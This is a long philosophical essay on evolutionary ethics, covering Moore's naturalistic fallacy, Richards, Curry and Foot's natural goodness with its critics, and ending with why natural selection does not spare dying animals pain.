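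The history of life does little to support these principles, attractive as they are. Bacteria have lived on earth for more than three billion years and still greatly outnumber animals, so a biologist who cared about persistence or numbers would describe the main direction of evolution differently. Huxley picked out the one lineage that led to humans because it produced things such as knowledge and art, which he already had reason to value. He relies on the same standard again when he refers to possibilities that people value for their own sake. If these things are worth having, they would be no less so if they had appeared by a fluke.

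The trend itself may not show that anything pushes life towards complexity. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life began about as simple as it could be, so it could only become more complex. Even if lineages were equally likely to become simpler or more complex after that, the complexity of the most complex creature alive would tend to rise over time, while most creatures stayed simple. Huxley could accept this and still say that the upper level has risen, but it would be harder for him to say that people who promote complexity are continuing what evolution was already doing.

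### The open-question argument

Moore believed that people keep accepting arguments like Spencer's because they half believe that "good" simply means "more evolved" or "natural". He called this mistake the naturalistic fallacy. He counted as natural anything that exists in time and that the natural sciences or psychology can study, so his charge also applies to someone who says that "good" means "pleasant" or "what people desire". He used the same name for the mistake of defining "good" by something beyond the natural world.

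Moore tests such definitions with the open-question argument. Suppose "good" meant "more evolved". Then asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be the same as asking whether more evolved conduct is more evolved, and anyone who understood the words would know the answer. But people who understand both expressions can still wonder or disagree about whether more evolved conduct is good. Moore concludes that the expressions don't mean the same thing. He thought that defining "good" as any other natural property would fail in the same way, and that "good" must therefore stand for a simple quality that nobody can define.

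*Naturalistic Ethics* applies the test to health, which seems to favour the other side because it is a biological fact and surely good. Moore asks how health can be defined without the idea of goodness. He suggests that it is the normal state of an organism, which he takes to be the same as the state that evolution preserves. By this definition the gifts of Socrates and Shakespeare would count as diseases, since neither man was normal. Some writers of Moore's day had used a supposed proof that genius is diseased to suggest that people should not encourage it. Moore does not deny that health is good, but he argues that a medical definition cannot settle the matter, because when we call health obviously good we are often already using "health" to mean a good condition of the body.

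The American philosopher William Frankena replied in 1939 that calling this a fallacy assumes what Moore had to prove. Moore accuses anyone who defines "good" as "pleasant" of confusing two properties. But that person believes the two words name a single property, and if he is right, he has confused nothing. Moore therefore has to show first that there are two properties. Frankena allowed that people who accept such definitions might be blind to a quality that Moore could see, but he pointed out that Moore might equally be seeing a quality that wasn't there.

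The open-question argument does not supply the missing proof. A correct definition can surprise people who have used a word for years, so a question can feel open even when the two expressions in it mean the same thing. Two expressions can also differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. In 1780 people knew what "water" meant but could still doubt that water was a compound of two gases, which it is. Many philosophers who think that goodness is a natural property now defend their view by analogy with cases like this, and no longer claim to be reporting what the word "good" means.

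This reply helps Spencer less than it helps naturalism in general. Chemists found out what water is by burning hydrogen in oxygen and collecting the water that formed. Someone who says that goodness is the property of being more evolved would need comparable evidence. The obvious source is our firmest judgements about what is good and bad, and these fit the proposal poorly. For example, a parasite may be superbly adapted to its host and cause nothing but misery. Moore's points about the cooling earth and the need for a standard of progress also hold even if the open-question argument fails, because neither depends on what "good" means.

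### Richards and the evolved rule of inference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes attempts to use evolution to explain moral behaviour from attempts to use it to justify moral claims, and warns that there is no simple step from one to the other. The historian of science Robert J. Richards tried to make that step in 1986. Five philosophers criticised his argument in the journal that had published it, and he restated it in his reply, *Justification Through Biological Faith*.

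Richards asks his readers to grant a story about human evolution. Selection among relatives and among groups made our ancestors care about the welfare of their community, help people in distress at some cost to themselves, and approve when others did so. It also gave them ways of reasoning. Some of these are logical, such as the rule that takes us from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Others are moral, and the one he relies on is

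> From "Action *x* enhances the community good", conclude "I ought to perform *x*".

Suppose someone sees a child drowning and concludes that she ought to try to save it. If Hume is right, she seems to need a further premise about what we ought to do. Richards answers that she needs no such premise, because she can get from the fact to the conclusion by a rule of inference, just as we use rules of logic without adding them as premises.

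Richards argues that because we have evolved to be altruistic, we ought to act altruistically. This inference relies on a more general rule, that a thing which is fundamentally of some kind ought to act as things of that kind do. If someone disputes the rule, he thinks philosophers can defend it as they defend rules of logic, by showing that it agrees with judgements we are already confident about. He also argues that every moral theory depends on some empirical assumptions, so it is unfair to object only when they come from biology.

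Richards is right that rules differ from premises, but anyone can turn a doubtful premise into a rule. A racist could say that he reasons by the rule "From 'this harms only outsiders', conclude 'I may do it'", and selection might well have given people a tendency to reason like that. A rule of inference is sound if it doesn't lead from truths to falsehoods, and the fact that we evolved to follow it doesn't show that it is sound. Richards cites a study of psychologists, biologists and physicists without training in logic, in which 11 per cent failed to recognise the rule about "if A then B" as valid. Almost 60 per cent failed to recognise its companion, from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". He uses these figures to show that people must learn to apply principles that selection has instilled in them, but the figures also suggest that the validity of a rule doesn't depend on how many of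 us accept it.

The more general rule, about what a thing fundamentally is, has a similar weakness. If a cuckoo chick is fundamentally a nest parasite, then it ought to push the other eggs out of the nest. This sounds right if "ought" means we should expect it, as in "the train ought to be here by now." But that doesn't mean the chick has a reason to do it or that anyone should help. Richards needs a moral "ought" in the human case, and the rule seems to support only a predictive one.

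Alan Gewirth, who held that reason alone could justify moral rules, objected that evolution has also given us murderous impulses. If evolution explains both helping and killing, that explanation gives us no reason to choose one over the other. Richards replied that the two have different causes, since selection among groups favoured altruism while other pressures favoured aggression. He called humans moral beings in the sense that they have a capacity to act morally, just as Aristotle called them rational animals although they often reason badly. His reply is a fair answer about causes, but both impulses raised our ancestors' fitness, and Richards treats only the altruistic one as the source of duties because altruism is what he means by morality.

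Richards comes close to saying so in his reply to William Hughes, who had suggested that the meaning of moral words might change as humans evolve. Richards imagines that altruism disappears and people adopt "if it feels good, do it" as their highest moral principle. He says they would then be moral "in name only". So selection can't make the principle moral by favouring people who follow it, and a trait's evolutionary success does not justify acting on it.

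Other critics doubted the evolutionary story. Laurence Thomas pointed out that an altruist in a society of egoists would do badly, and Roger Trigg argued that selection could not have produced a wish to help strangers who will never help in return. Richards answered Thomas by distinguishing an empirical justification of altruism, which shows why it evolved, from a moral one, which shows why someone should act on it. He told Trigg that everyday kindness barely reduces an altruist's chances of passing on genes and could have helped small tribes compete with others. He admits that he asks readers to assume this without proof, and biologists still disagree about how much selection among groups has mattered outside the laboratory. His claim is conditional, so its logic could hold even if the evolutionary story were false. The argument would then give us no reason to accept its conclusion, though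 presumably we would still be obliged to save the child.

Hughes also complained that "the community good" is empty until somebody says who belongs to the community and what is good for it. Richards agrees that culture and reason have to fill this in, and compares the evolved urge to a grammar that needs words. He accepts the uncomfortable result that an Inca priest who sacrificed a virgin each year for the sake of his people acted morally if he meant to promote their welfare. We have since learned that such acts don't promote it. Richards also says that we evolved to recognise our kin by similarity and nearness, and that we have learned through culture and reason how superficial differences of skin colour and religion are. Reason therefore corrects the evolved urge just where most people would want moral guidance, although Richards himself says that reason only finds means to ends that selection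 has set.

The philosopher Michael Ruse drew the opposite lesson from a similar account of evolution. *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* (Ruse, 2009) opens with a sentence he wrote with E. O. Wilson in 1985, which calls ethics an illusion that selection produced to make us cooperate well. According to Richards, Ruse agrees with most philosophers that facts can't justify moral claims, but adds that nothing else justifies them either.

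### Curry's values without fitness

In *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, Oliver Curry (2006) defends a kind of evolutionary ethics that does not depend on evolution having a direction or on a new rule of inference. He starts from Hume's own view that our passions set our ends and reason works out how to reach them. If you want to get to Grand Central Station and the number 4 train goes there, you ought to take it. Likewise, if you want to punish cheats and Derek cheated, you ought to punish Derek. Neither argument breaks Hume's rule, because each includes a desire as well as a fact.

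For Hume, some of our passions, including sympathy and affection for our families, are moral because they promote the common good. Curry adds that these passions came from natural selection, which gave our ancestors adaptations for cooperating, such as caring for relatives, trading favours and settling disputes peacefully. He then identifies values with the immediate goals of our adaptations, and moral values with the immediate goals of those for cooperation.

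The word "immediate" separates this view from the claim that fitness is good. Curry locates value in the happiness that a loving parent wants for a child, not in the fitness that explains why such parents are common. If a man adopts a daughter who is unrelated to him, looking after her does nothing for his inclusive fitness, but her happiness can matter to him as much as that of a child he had fathered. Curry also agrees with Peter Singer that E. O. Wilson argued badly when he inferred a duty not to endanger the common gene pool from the fact that our genes come from it. Wilson needed a premise about the value of our genes' survival, and he hadn't given one.

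Curry mainly aims to show that nothing people call "the naturalistic fallacy" refutes this position. He finds eight supposed mistakes under that name, including moving from "is" to "ought", following the direction of evolution, and assuming that whatever is natural or already exists is good. He agrees that some of these are mistakes but doesn't make them himself, because he thinks that evolution has no direction and that a passion is moral only if it promotes the common good.

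Curry is less convincing when he claims Moore as an ally. He reads Moore as holding, like Hume, that goodness is in the mind and not in the world outside it. But Moore writes that to call good a feeling is to commit the naturalistic fallacy, because we can always ask whether the feeling is good. Moore would surely have asked the same about the goals of our cooperative passions. Curry can't rely on Moore's agreement here, so he needs Frankena's reply or some other reason to think that an open question doesn't settle the matter.

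A different objection is that Curry can explain our moral values but not justify them. He answers by comparing moral goodness to sweetness. Humans like sugar because it gave their ancestors energy, and it would be odd to accept this and still ask whether sugar is *really* sweet, since nothing makes it sweet apart from how it tastes to us. If our passions determine what is morally good, it is just as odd to ask whether the things they favour are really good. Curry says that every justification has to stop somewhere. Theologians stop at God's commands, and followers of Hume at certain passions. He rejects the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's proposal that our moral sense is justified if it approves of itself when we reflect on it, because this relies on the moral sense to justify itself.

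The comparison shows that Curry's position is consistent, but not that it is true, and he accepts that a realist who believed in a standard of goodness outside human psychology could reject it. His answer is also harder to accept because morality differs from sweetness. Nobody argues people out of tasting sugar as sweet, but people do change their minds about whom they should care for, and often think their earlier view was wrong.

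Curry could reply that one passion has corrected another, or that people have learned more about what serves the common good. He would then have to say whose good that is. He lists "the public good", "the general interests of society" and "the good of mankind" as phrases that Hume used for the same thing. But when a village plans to raid its neighbour, the raid serves the interests of its own society and not the good of mankind. The raiders may trust one another, share the plunder fairly and punish any man who runs away, all of which draws on adaptations for cooperation. The villagers can't learn from an account of how those adaptations evolved whether their society's interests or the good of mankind ought to count.

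## The view that living kinds carry their own standards

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot looked for a standard in the way each kind of living thing lives now. She took little interest in how species came to exist, and she did not think that evolution leads towards anything better. She called a living thing naturally good if it is as members of its kind should be, and she argued that moral goodness is natural goodness in the human will. If she was right, a good person is as much a part of nature as an oak with deep roots, and we don't have to judge either by its fitness.

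### From bobcats to promises

Foot started from Peter Geach's view that "good" works like "small", in that we have to know what kind of thing we are judging. A brown dog is a dog and is brown, but we can't say that a small dog is a dog and is simply small, since it may be huge beside a mouse. Foot's example is a book that is bad as philosophy but good for sending its reader to sleep.

Her former student Michael Thompson explained where the standard for judging living things might come from. He studied sentences like those in field guides, such as "the bobcat breeds in spring". These sentences, like the one about the worker bee's sting, describe a kind of living thing, which he calls a life form, and they allow for exceptions. Millum's example is that human beings have 32 teeth, although most people don't have the full set.

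The sentence about teeth therefore can't mean that all humans have 32, or that most do. Thompson also has a logical argument for this, which Odenbaugh explains in *Nothing in ethics makes sense except in the light of evolution?* (2017). If the cat has four legs and the cat has whiskers, then the cat has four legs and whiskers. Sentences with "most" don't combine in this way. If 60 per cent of a species have one feature and 60 per cent have another, as few as 20 per cent may have both. Adding "in normal conditions" doesn't help either, because what is normal depends on the life form. Permanent darkness is normal for a cave fish but not for a sunflower.

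Thompson thinks we need such descriptions even to see what a living thing is doing. Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, repeats Thompson's example of a dividing cell. The division is reproduction in a bacterium but part of growth in a human body, and nobody could tell which it was by looking at the cell alone.

Foot used these descriptions to judge individuals. The wolf hunts in packs, so a wolf that never joins the hunt is defective in that respect. But a missing feature matters only if it plays a part in the animal's life, and Foot thought a blue tit without the blue patch on its head could live as well as any other.

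She judged humans by the same pattern. We need other people to do things we can't force them to do, and promises let us rely on them. Someone who breaks promises whenever it suits him therefore falls short as a human being, as the lone wolf falls short as a wolf. Keeping a promise may seriously harm a particular person, but this doesn't count against her claim, just as swiftness is good in a deer even if the swiftest deer sometimes runs into a trap.

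Foot also saw a large difference between humans and wolves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018, revised by John Hacker-Wright in August 2026) quotes her remark that animals go for the good things they see, whereas "human beings go for what they see as good". We act for reasons and can respond to them well or badly. Foot thought vices are defects in how we respond to reasons. Poor eyesight is a natural defect too, but we don't blame people for it, because it isn't a defect of the will.

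Rosalind Hursthouse made the standard more definite in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She judges a social animal by whether its parts, bodily processes, actions and emotions serve four ends in the way characteristic of its species: its own survival, the continuance of the species, its characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of its group. A wolf that eats what the pack kills but never helps with the hunt is defective, even if it is well fed.

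Because Hursthouse counts pain separately from reproduction, she can call an animal defective if it breeds well but has a painful condition that others of its kind escape. She can't say the same about pain that is characteristic of the kind, so if every member of a species dies in agony, that doesn't make any of them defective on her account.

### Functions that come from selection

Foot and Hursthouse both kept their accounts separate from evolutionary biology. Hursthouse wrote that her evaluations do not treat living things as good or defective "as replicators of their genes". Other philosophers look to evolutionary biology for norms in nature. A heart that can't pump blood isn't doing what it is supposed to do, and they use natural selection to explain what "supposed to" means here.

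The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. The heart's function is to circulate blood, for example, because that effect explains why hearts are there. Christopher Boorse replied with the example of a gas leak that knocks out the scientist who would otherwise have repaired it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, but knocking him out is not its function.

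Ruth Millikan's account avoids the problem by requiring a history of copying. A sparrow's mottled brown feathers have the function of camouflage because they are copies of earlier sparrows' feathers and exist today partly because those feathers hid the birds from predators. The gas leak is not a copy of earlier leaks that knocked people out. A sparrow's nest gets its function indirectly, from the inherited behaviour that produces it. Something can also have a function it hardly ever performs. For example, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though most never do.

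A trait's selected function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. Robert Cummins defined functions differently, as what a part can contribute to the abilities of the whole system. A heart that can't pump contributes nothing to circulation, so by his definition it has no pumping function to fail to perform. This is why Odenbaugh thinks philosophers who want to get norms from biology have to rely on selected functions.

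William Casebeer applied such functions to ethics in *Natural Ethical Facts* (2003). He argued that moral claims are claims about whether people are functioning properly, and he looked to fairly recent selection to identify those functions. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, counts him among the "optimists", who think that an evolutionary account of morality can support particular moral claims. If Casebeer is right, scientists can help discover what is morally good, but we would have to accept whatever functions they discover, including repellent ones.

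### The evolutionary objection

Some objections from evolution don't apply to Foot's view. David Hull argued that a species has no essential properties, because evolution could remove any feature it has now. Philip Kitcher added that our descendants could lose the power to reason. Odenbaugh replies on Foot's behalf that a kind needn't have an unchangeable essence. As Richard Boyd suggested, it can be a cluster of properties that shared causes keep together for a time. Hunting in packs can therefore be characteristic of wolves today even if their descendants will hunt alone.

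William FitzPatrick raised a more serious objection in 2000. He argued that biologists ultimately explain what a trait is for by how it helps genes replicate. Male elephant seals sometimes injure or kill each other fighting for exclusive access to females. The disposition to fight performs its function if it helps spread the males' genes, even when it ruins a particular male's life. FitzPatrick concluded that a trait's function need not be good for the animal that has it.

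Moosavi points out that Foot didn't equate flourishing with welfare. If bloody fights belong to the characteristic life of a male elephant seal, as they may, then a male that fights is flourishing in her sense, however much the fighting hurts him. But FitzPatrick can restate his objection. If functions serve genes, they will match an animal's characteristic life only where that life also serves genes, and Foot has given no reason to expect that it always will.

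The objection is more disturbing when applied to humans. Chrisoula Andreou noted in 2006 that evolutionary biologists look for functions in nasty as well as nice behaviour, including mothers' killing of infants of one sex. Whether any such behaviour is an adaptation is a matter for evidence, but if some is, the right description of our species might be that the human mother raises infants with good prospects and abandons or kills the others. On this reading of natural goodness, a mother who kept a sickly baby would be defective and her devotion would be a vice.

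Odenbaugh's main example is Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer's hypothesis that rape is an adaptation in men whom women don't choose as partners. He thinks they are wrong, because they have no evidence that men differ in this respect for genetic reasons, and because the hypothesis doesn't explain the rape of children or of women past childbearing age. But he argues that the wrongness of rape shouldn't depend on their hypothesis being false. This seems right, because people who condemn rape don't base that judgment on genetic evidence.

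Customs can have selected functions too, and Odenbaugh asks whether these would give better results. In the nineteenth century the Nuer and the Dinka lived in the same marshes of southern Sudan with the same technology but different customs. Nuer raiders often outnumbered the Dinka by two to one, and between 1820 and 1860 they took over much Dinka land, killing some of its people and absorbing others. If Nuer customs spread because they helped their groups displace others, then displacing others is their function, and a Nuer group that left its neighbours in peace would have been malfunctioning.

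Millum argues against Foot using the example of honesty, so he need not assume that anything so brutal is an adaptation. A deer could run faster with longer legs and less fat, but it would take longer to mature and have smaller reserves of energy, so selection favours a moderate speed. He thinks selection likewise favours moderate honesty, because we benefit from keeping promises to friends and business partners but not to strangers we will never meet again. The best-functioning human would therefore be honest only within limits. If functioning well were the same as being morally good, we could criticise someone morally for being kind to strangers. Millum finds this absurd and concludes that "well-functioning" and "morally good" mean different things.

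Millum takes his limits on honesty from simple models of repeated cooperation. In small groups, where people gossip and cheats are rarely sure of getting away with it, selection may have favoured more honesty than these models predict. But for a believer in selected functions to be right, the degree of honesty that left the most descendants would have to be the degree that morality requires, which would be an astonishing coincidence.

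### Two replies in Foot's defence

Thompson and Foot reply that their critics have misunderstood what kind of claim they are making. Thompson says that his descriptions of living kinds are "in no sense hypotheses about the past". Foot holds that when we call a feature an adaptation, we say something about the history of the species, whereas when we state its function, we say what part it plays in the lives of individuals now. Hacker-Wright describes Foot's view as a logical theory about statements about living things, which doesn't compete with biologists' explanations.

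FitzPatrick objected that without history we can't tell a function from a lucky benefit. Micah Lott answers that the life cycle of the kind is enough to tell them apart. A limp may save a deer by keeping it away from hunters, but limping has no place in the characteristic life of deer, so this benefit is not a function of the limp.

Millum doubts that people can reliably find out what a feature is for by thinking about how a species lives. Many male crickets and katydids give their mates a bag of food, which might nourish the offspring or might keep the female mating for longer. The biologist Darryl Gwynne traced the gift's origins in the insects' family tree and studied how its size affected sperm transfer. He found that in most crickets the gift serves to prolong mating. Foot's remark about the blue tit's patch shows how easily a judgement made without such research can go wrong. The patch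 reflects ultraviolet light, which birds can see and we can't, and biologists reported in the late 1990s that females prefer males with brighter patches.

Foot's defenders can accept this evidence and correct the description of the blue tit. The evidence shows what the patch does in the birds' lives now, which is what Foot's account of function requires. Her defenders deny only that a feature's function must be an effect that caused the feature to evolve.

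Their other reply, which Lott gives, is that humans characteristically live by practical reason, working out what there is good reason to do and acting on it. We can learn from science how people reason and why they came to reason that way, but we need practical wisdom to judge which of their reasons are good. So discovering that infanticide is an adaptation would not show that it belongs to a good human life. A mother who killed a daughter to improve her chances of having a son would have a defective will, because she would be ignoring the strong reason the girl's life gives her not to do it.

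Foot drew a similar distinction about having children. She thought that being unable to reproduce is a defect in a human being, but choosing not to have children isn't a defective choice, because "human good is not the same as plant or animal good". Hacker-Wright therefore thinks people misread her if they say she based the virtues on survival and reproduction.

He also says that for Foot, good reasoning depends on the kind of creature that is reasoning. Human children are helpless for years, so a human who saw no reason to look after them would be reasoning badly. Rational creatures that hatched fully grown and able to feed themselves might have no such reason. Human nature affects what we ought to do by affecting what counts as a good reason for us, and merely having an evolved urge doesn't give us a reason to act on it.

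### How much of the link with biology survives

Moosavi thinks these replies solve one problem by creating another. If natural goodness consists in performing selected functions, it is clearly part of nature but doesn't match our moral judgements. If we instead use practical wisdom to decide what is naturally good in humans, it will match them, but it is no longer clear why we should call it natural. The view was attractive because it seemed to make goodness both part of nature and consistent with our moral judgements.

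Moosavi suggests defending moral norms as natural because they are continuous with the norms that apply to oaks and owls. This works only if oaks and owls really have such norms, and it isn't just convenient to talk as if they did. Lott and Hacker-Wright argue that biologists can't avoid these norms, because they need the idea of a life form to pick out living things to study. Moosavi replies that scientists often drop the ideas they started with. Organic chemists first studied substances from plants and animals, which they thought contained a vital force. When they found the same substances in non-living sources, they redefined their subject as the chemistry of carbon compounds and gave up the idea of a vital force. Biologists may likewise be able to define a gene by how it replicates and helps to build proteins, without mentioning any life form.

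Odenbaugh adds that an idea can be useful, even indispensable, without being true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires because this works, whether or not such states literally exist. Odenbaugh compares philosophers who insist that living things have norms beyond anything science describes to the vitalists, who believed in a vital force. The comparison seems harsh, since Thompson proposes no extra force that would change how an oak grows. But Thompson still needs to give a reason to think the oak's standards are more than our way of describing it.

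Biology may yet help Foot's defenders. Moosavi reports that a number of biologists and philosophers now reject the view that organisms are vehicles for their genes. They think the ability of whole organisms to adjust as they develop plays a leading part in evolution. Odenbaugh, a critic of Foot, also denies that evolutionary theory makes gene replication the end that all functions serve. A biology centred on organisms could include something like a standard for each kind, though it might not be Thompson's.

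Even if biologists do vindicate life forms, they will settle less about humans than about owls. Foot says something is plainly wrong with the sight of an owl that can't see in the dark, and we can learn this by watching how owls feed themselves. When we watch humans, we see them both keep and break promises. We can't choose between "humans keep their promises" and "humans keep promises when someone is watching" by counting cases, because Thompson's descriptions don't depend on numbers. Nor can we appeal to evolutionary history, which Foot excludes, or simply to survival and reproduction, which she says don't decide what is a good choice for humans. We prefer the first description because we think people live better when they can trust one another, which is a reasonable judgement but already a moral one.

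Foot's defenders disagree about what this means for her view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lott argued in 2020 that her view is compatible with moral facts that can't be reduced to any others, which is close to what Moore believed. Moosavi answered in 2022 that it remains a form of naturalism, because good moral reasoning tracks what it is to be a good human being, and humans are living things. Either way, her defenders avoid the conclusion that infanticide might be good by giving up the hope that biology could show it to be bad. Biologists can still tell us that children need years of care and that people do badly alone. These facts matter a great deal to ethics, but philosophers would use them even without the idea of natural goodness.

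### A failing heart and a peaceful seal

Another doubt is that, even if living things have standards of their own, failing to meet one may not give anyone a reason to correct the failure. Suppose a vet at a marine park examines a male elephant seal whose heart is pumping weakly and who shows no interest in fighting other males. His heart is failing at its function. If selection favoured aggression in males because it won them mates, then whatever makes males aggressive is also failing at its function in him. The vet has a reason to treat his heart, because otherwise he will weaken and die, but she has no reason to make him aggressive, which would only get him hurt.

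The vet's reason to treat the heart comes from what will happen to the seal. It can't come from the statement about the heart's function, because the two statements about function have the same form and the same kind of evidence behind them. Human patients can also have reasons to stop a part of the body from working. A man who chooses to have a vasectomy, for example, asks a surgeon to prevent two small ducts from doing what selection favoured them for.

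Foot's own standard has the same limitation when applied to the seal. A male that won't fight may be defective as an elephant seal, but this gives nobody a reason to cure him. Foot could accept this, because she claimed only that natural goodness bears on reasons in the human case, where we are judging the will.

Philippa Foot had earlier held that a person who cared nothing for morality could be wicked without being irrational. "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972) compared morality with etiquette. Someone who talks about money at dinner may be rude whether he cares or not, but he has no reason to stop unless he wants to be polite.

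Foot had changed her mind by the time of *Natural Goodness*, partly because of an argument by Warren Quinn. Quinn argued that if being rational means getting what you want efficiently, a cruel man is rational when he carries out his cruelties well, and it is hard to see why anyone should value rationality highly. Foot concluded that we should start from clear cases of good and foolish choices and fit our theory of rationality to them. On this view, someone who ignores another person's suffering is already reasoning badly, so he can't use his lack of concern to show that he has no reason to help.

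Levy grants that natural goodness may be some sort of goodness but denies that it can be a foundation for practical rationality. The example of the peaceful seal supports his view. If "defective" means the same for a seal as for a human, calling someone defective doesn't by itself give him a reason to change. If calling a human will defective does give a reason to change, that reason must come from something humans don't share with seals.

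One of Foot's last examples was a farm boy from the Sudetenland who refused to join the SS and was sentenced to death. She thought his choice was rational, although it went against his interests and perhaps against a strong desire to live. He told his family he would rather die than stain his conscience with "such deeds of horror". The horror of the deeds was reason enough to refuse, and knowing that refusal was characteristic of his species would not have given him a better one.

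## Why selection does not spare dying animals their pain

A vet can relieve the pain of an injured seal that can't be saved, but a seal dying of the same injury in the wild gets relief only if its own body provides it. Selection has produced eyes and wings, so it may seem odd that it hasn't also given animals an easy death. Writers who ask why usually use a caterpillar, a gazelle or an old elephant as their example.

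### The caterpillar, the gazelle and the elephant

Six months after the *Origin* came out, Darwin, in *To Asa Gray 22 May [1860]*, told the American botanist Asa Gray that there seemed to be "too much misery in the world" for him to see design and kindness everywhere. He could not believe that a good and all-powerful God had deliberately created the Ichneumonidae, a family of wasps, to feed inside living caterpillars. He was still inclined to think that the laws of nature were designed and the details left to chance, though this didn't satisfy him.

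Gould writes in *Nonmoral Nature* that the larger group these wasps belong to has more species than all the vertebrates combined. The wasps' habits vary. Some mothers pierce the caterpillar and lay their eggs inside it, and it carries on more or less normally until they hatch. Others lay an egg on its skin. A lively caterpillar could knock the egg off, so these mothers often paralyse the caterpillar with an injected poison. The larva eats the fat and digestive organs first and leaves the heart and central nervous system until last. If the caterpillar died early, it would rot before the larva had finished eating.

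Dawkins (1995), in *God's Utility Function*, wrote that nobody knew whether the sting of such wasps anaesthetises their prey as well as paralysing it. The sting might act like curare, which paralyses an animal without dulling what it feels. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre fed paralysed victims sugar and water, but this shows only that they were alive. Caterpillars may also be unable to feel anything, even before they are stung.

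If the caterpillars can feel pain, either the wasp's genes or the caterpillar's could have spared them. Yudkowsky, in *An Alien God*, on Read the Sequences, remarks that numbing the prey as well as paralysing it would put hardly any extra burden on the wasp. But the larva only needs a caterpillar that is still and fresh, which selection has made wasps very good at providing, and the caterpillar's pain makes no difference to how many larvae grow up. A gene that numbed paralysed caterpillars would not spread among caterpillars either, since any caterpillar it helped would be about to die without offspring.

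Dawkins imagines a gene that tranquillises gazelles just before a predator's killing bite. Selection would favour it only if calming the gazelle improved the gene's chances of reaching the next generation, and he finds it hard to see how it could. He therefore guesses that gazelles suffer "horrible pain and fear" when a predator runs them down.

Yudkowsky gives the example of old elephants, which starve after losing their last set of teeth. They have no predator to escape from and won't have any more young, so he says that a quick death or pleasant dreams wouldn't reduce their reproduction. A person would be easy to persuade to allow this, since it would help the elephant a great deal without reducing its reproduction, but he points out that there is "no one to argue with".

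The geologist and clergyman William Buckland, whose defence of God's goodness Gould describes, argued in the nineteenth century that meat-eating animals reduce total pain because they kill quickly and save their victims from disease and slow decay. Elephants are a problem for this argument, because few predators can kill a healthy adult and some elephants therefore live long enough to suffer the decay that Buckland thought lions prevented.

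A story that Dawkins borrows from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests why elephants' teeth run out. Henry Ford supposedly sent inspectors round American scrapyards to find out which parts of the Model T never failed. They reported that the kingpins always had years of life left, so Ford ordered lower-quality kingpins for future cars. Selection has a similar effect on bodies, because the material used to make one part outlast the rest would add more to fitness elsewhere. If few elephants in the past lived long enough to need another set of teeth, genes for growing one would have had little advantage. This may explain why old elephants starve, but it doesn't explain why starving has to be unpleasant.

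Yudkowsky's claim that an easy death would not reduce fitness needs a small correction, because an old elephant may still affect her relatives' reproduction, for instance by leading them to water or eating food they need. By Hamilton's rule, selection could favour a quick death if it left enough food for enough close relatives. But a quick, painful death would help them as much as a quick, painless one, so selection would not favour painlessness.

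### What pain does for an animal that may survive

The clearest evidence that pain is useful comes from people who can't feel it. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, describe people born unable to feel pain, who gradually damage their skin and joints, become deformed and die early. Much of the harm comes from sitting or standing still. Most of us shift our weight many times an hour without noticing, because staying in one position becomes slightly uncomfortable. These movements protect the joints and keep blood flowing to the skin. Some patients who have lost feeling through leprosy let cigarettes burn their fingers down to the bone.

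Pain also helps after an injury. A damaged area becomes more sensitive, so the animal keeps it still and the tissue can heal. Cries of pain may warn others or bring help. Hunger similarly helps an elephant, which has to eat for most of the day and would soon be in danger if it stopped wanting to.

Selection can adjust how much pain animals feel because individuals differ, partly for genetic reasons. Nesse and Schulkin report that genes account for about 40 per cent of the variation in people's sensitivity to pain, and that some variants make a two- or threefold difference. If a gazelle that feels a bite and kicks free goes on to have young, they inherit her tendency to feel bites. Another gazelle that feels the same pain and kicks just as hard, but dies, has no more young, whether her last few minutes were agonising or peaceful. So the animals alive today inherited a response to injury that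 helped the ones who survived, but no way of switching it off when survival becomes impossible, because no ancestor left more descendants by having one.

Pain often seems excessive even in animals that are going to live. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains this by comparing the body's defences to smoke alarms, which we set to go off too easily because burnt toast is a smaller problem than a house fire. Suppose you hear a noise that may be a lion. Running away costs *C*ᵣ, being attacked costs *C*ₐ, and the chance that the noise is a lion is *p*. If running always saves you, you should run whenever

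*p* > *C*ᵣ / *C*ₐ.

In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running uses 100 calories and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so it is worth running whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. Nesse says that 99 per cent of these escapes will be false alarms, but that is true only of noises right at the threshold. The share for all escapes would be lower, because some noises are much more likely to be lions. False alarms could still greatly outnumber real ones even if the animal's defences were working perfectly.

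The same reasoning applies to pain. An animal loses only an afternoon by resting a healthy ankle, but running on a broken one can cripple it for life. We should therefore expect pain to come too often and last too long, which is partly why doctors can usually relieve it safely. But Nesse and Schulkin mention patients with osteoarthritis whose joints deteriorated faster when they took anti-inflammatory drugs.

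Nesse's rule has a grim consequence for dying animals, although he doesn't discuss them. If pain doesn't reduce the number of offspring an animal will have, *C*ᵣ is zero, and selection favours continued pain as long as there is any chance that it will help. When there is no chance left, pain and relief have the same effect on fitness, so selection favours neither.

The philosopher Colin McGinn reaches a similar conclusion in *The Cruel Gene*. He thinks pain has so little downside for the genes that they can be "lavish" with it, though he admits that he is personifying them. But he also claims that pain doesn't slow an animal down, which can't be right in general. Darwin wrote, in a passage that Nesse and Schulkin quote, that long-continued pain "lessens the power of action", and a sprained ankle does make it harder to run. If an animal has to run for its life, being slowed by pain could be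 fatal, so selection might then favour reducing the pain.

### The odds against a gene for painless death

In a species of 10,000 animals, a mutation might give one animal a new version of a gene that relieves pain only when death is certain. Every animal has two copies of the gene, so there are 20,000 copies, one of which is the new version. Some copies leave more descendants than others by luck, and after enough generations every copy will descend from just one of these 20,000. The new version has no effect on reproduction, so it is as likely as any other copy to be that one, which gives it a 1 in 20,000 chance of becoming universal.

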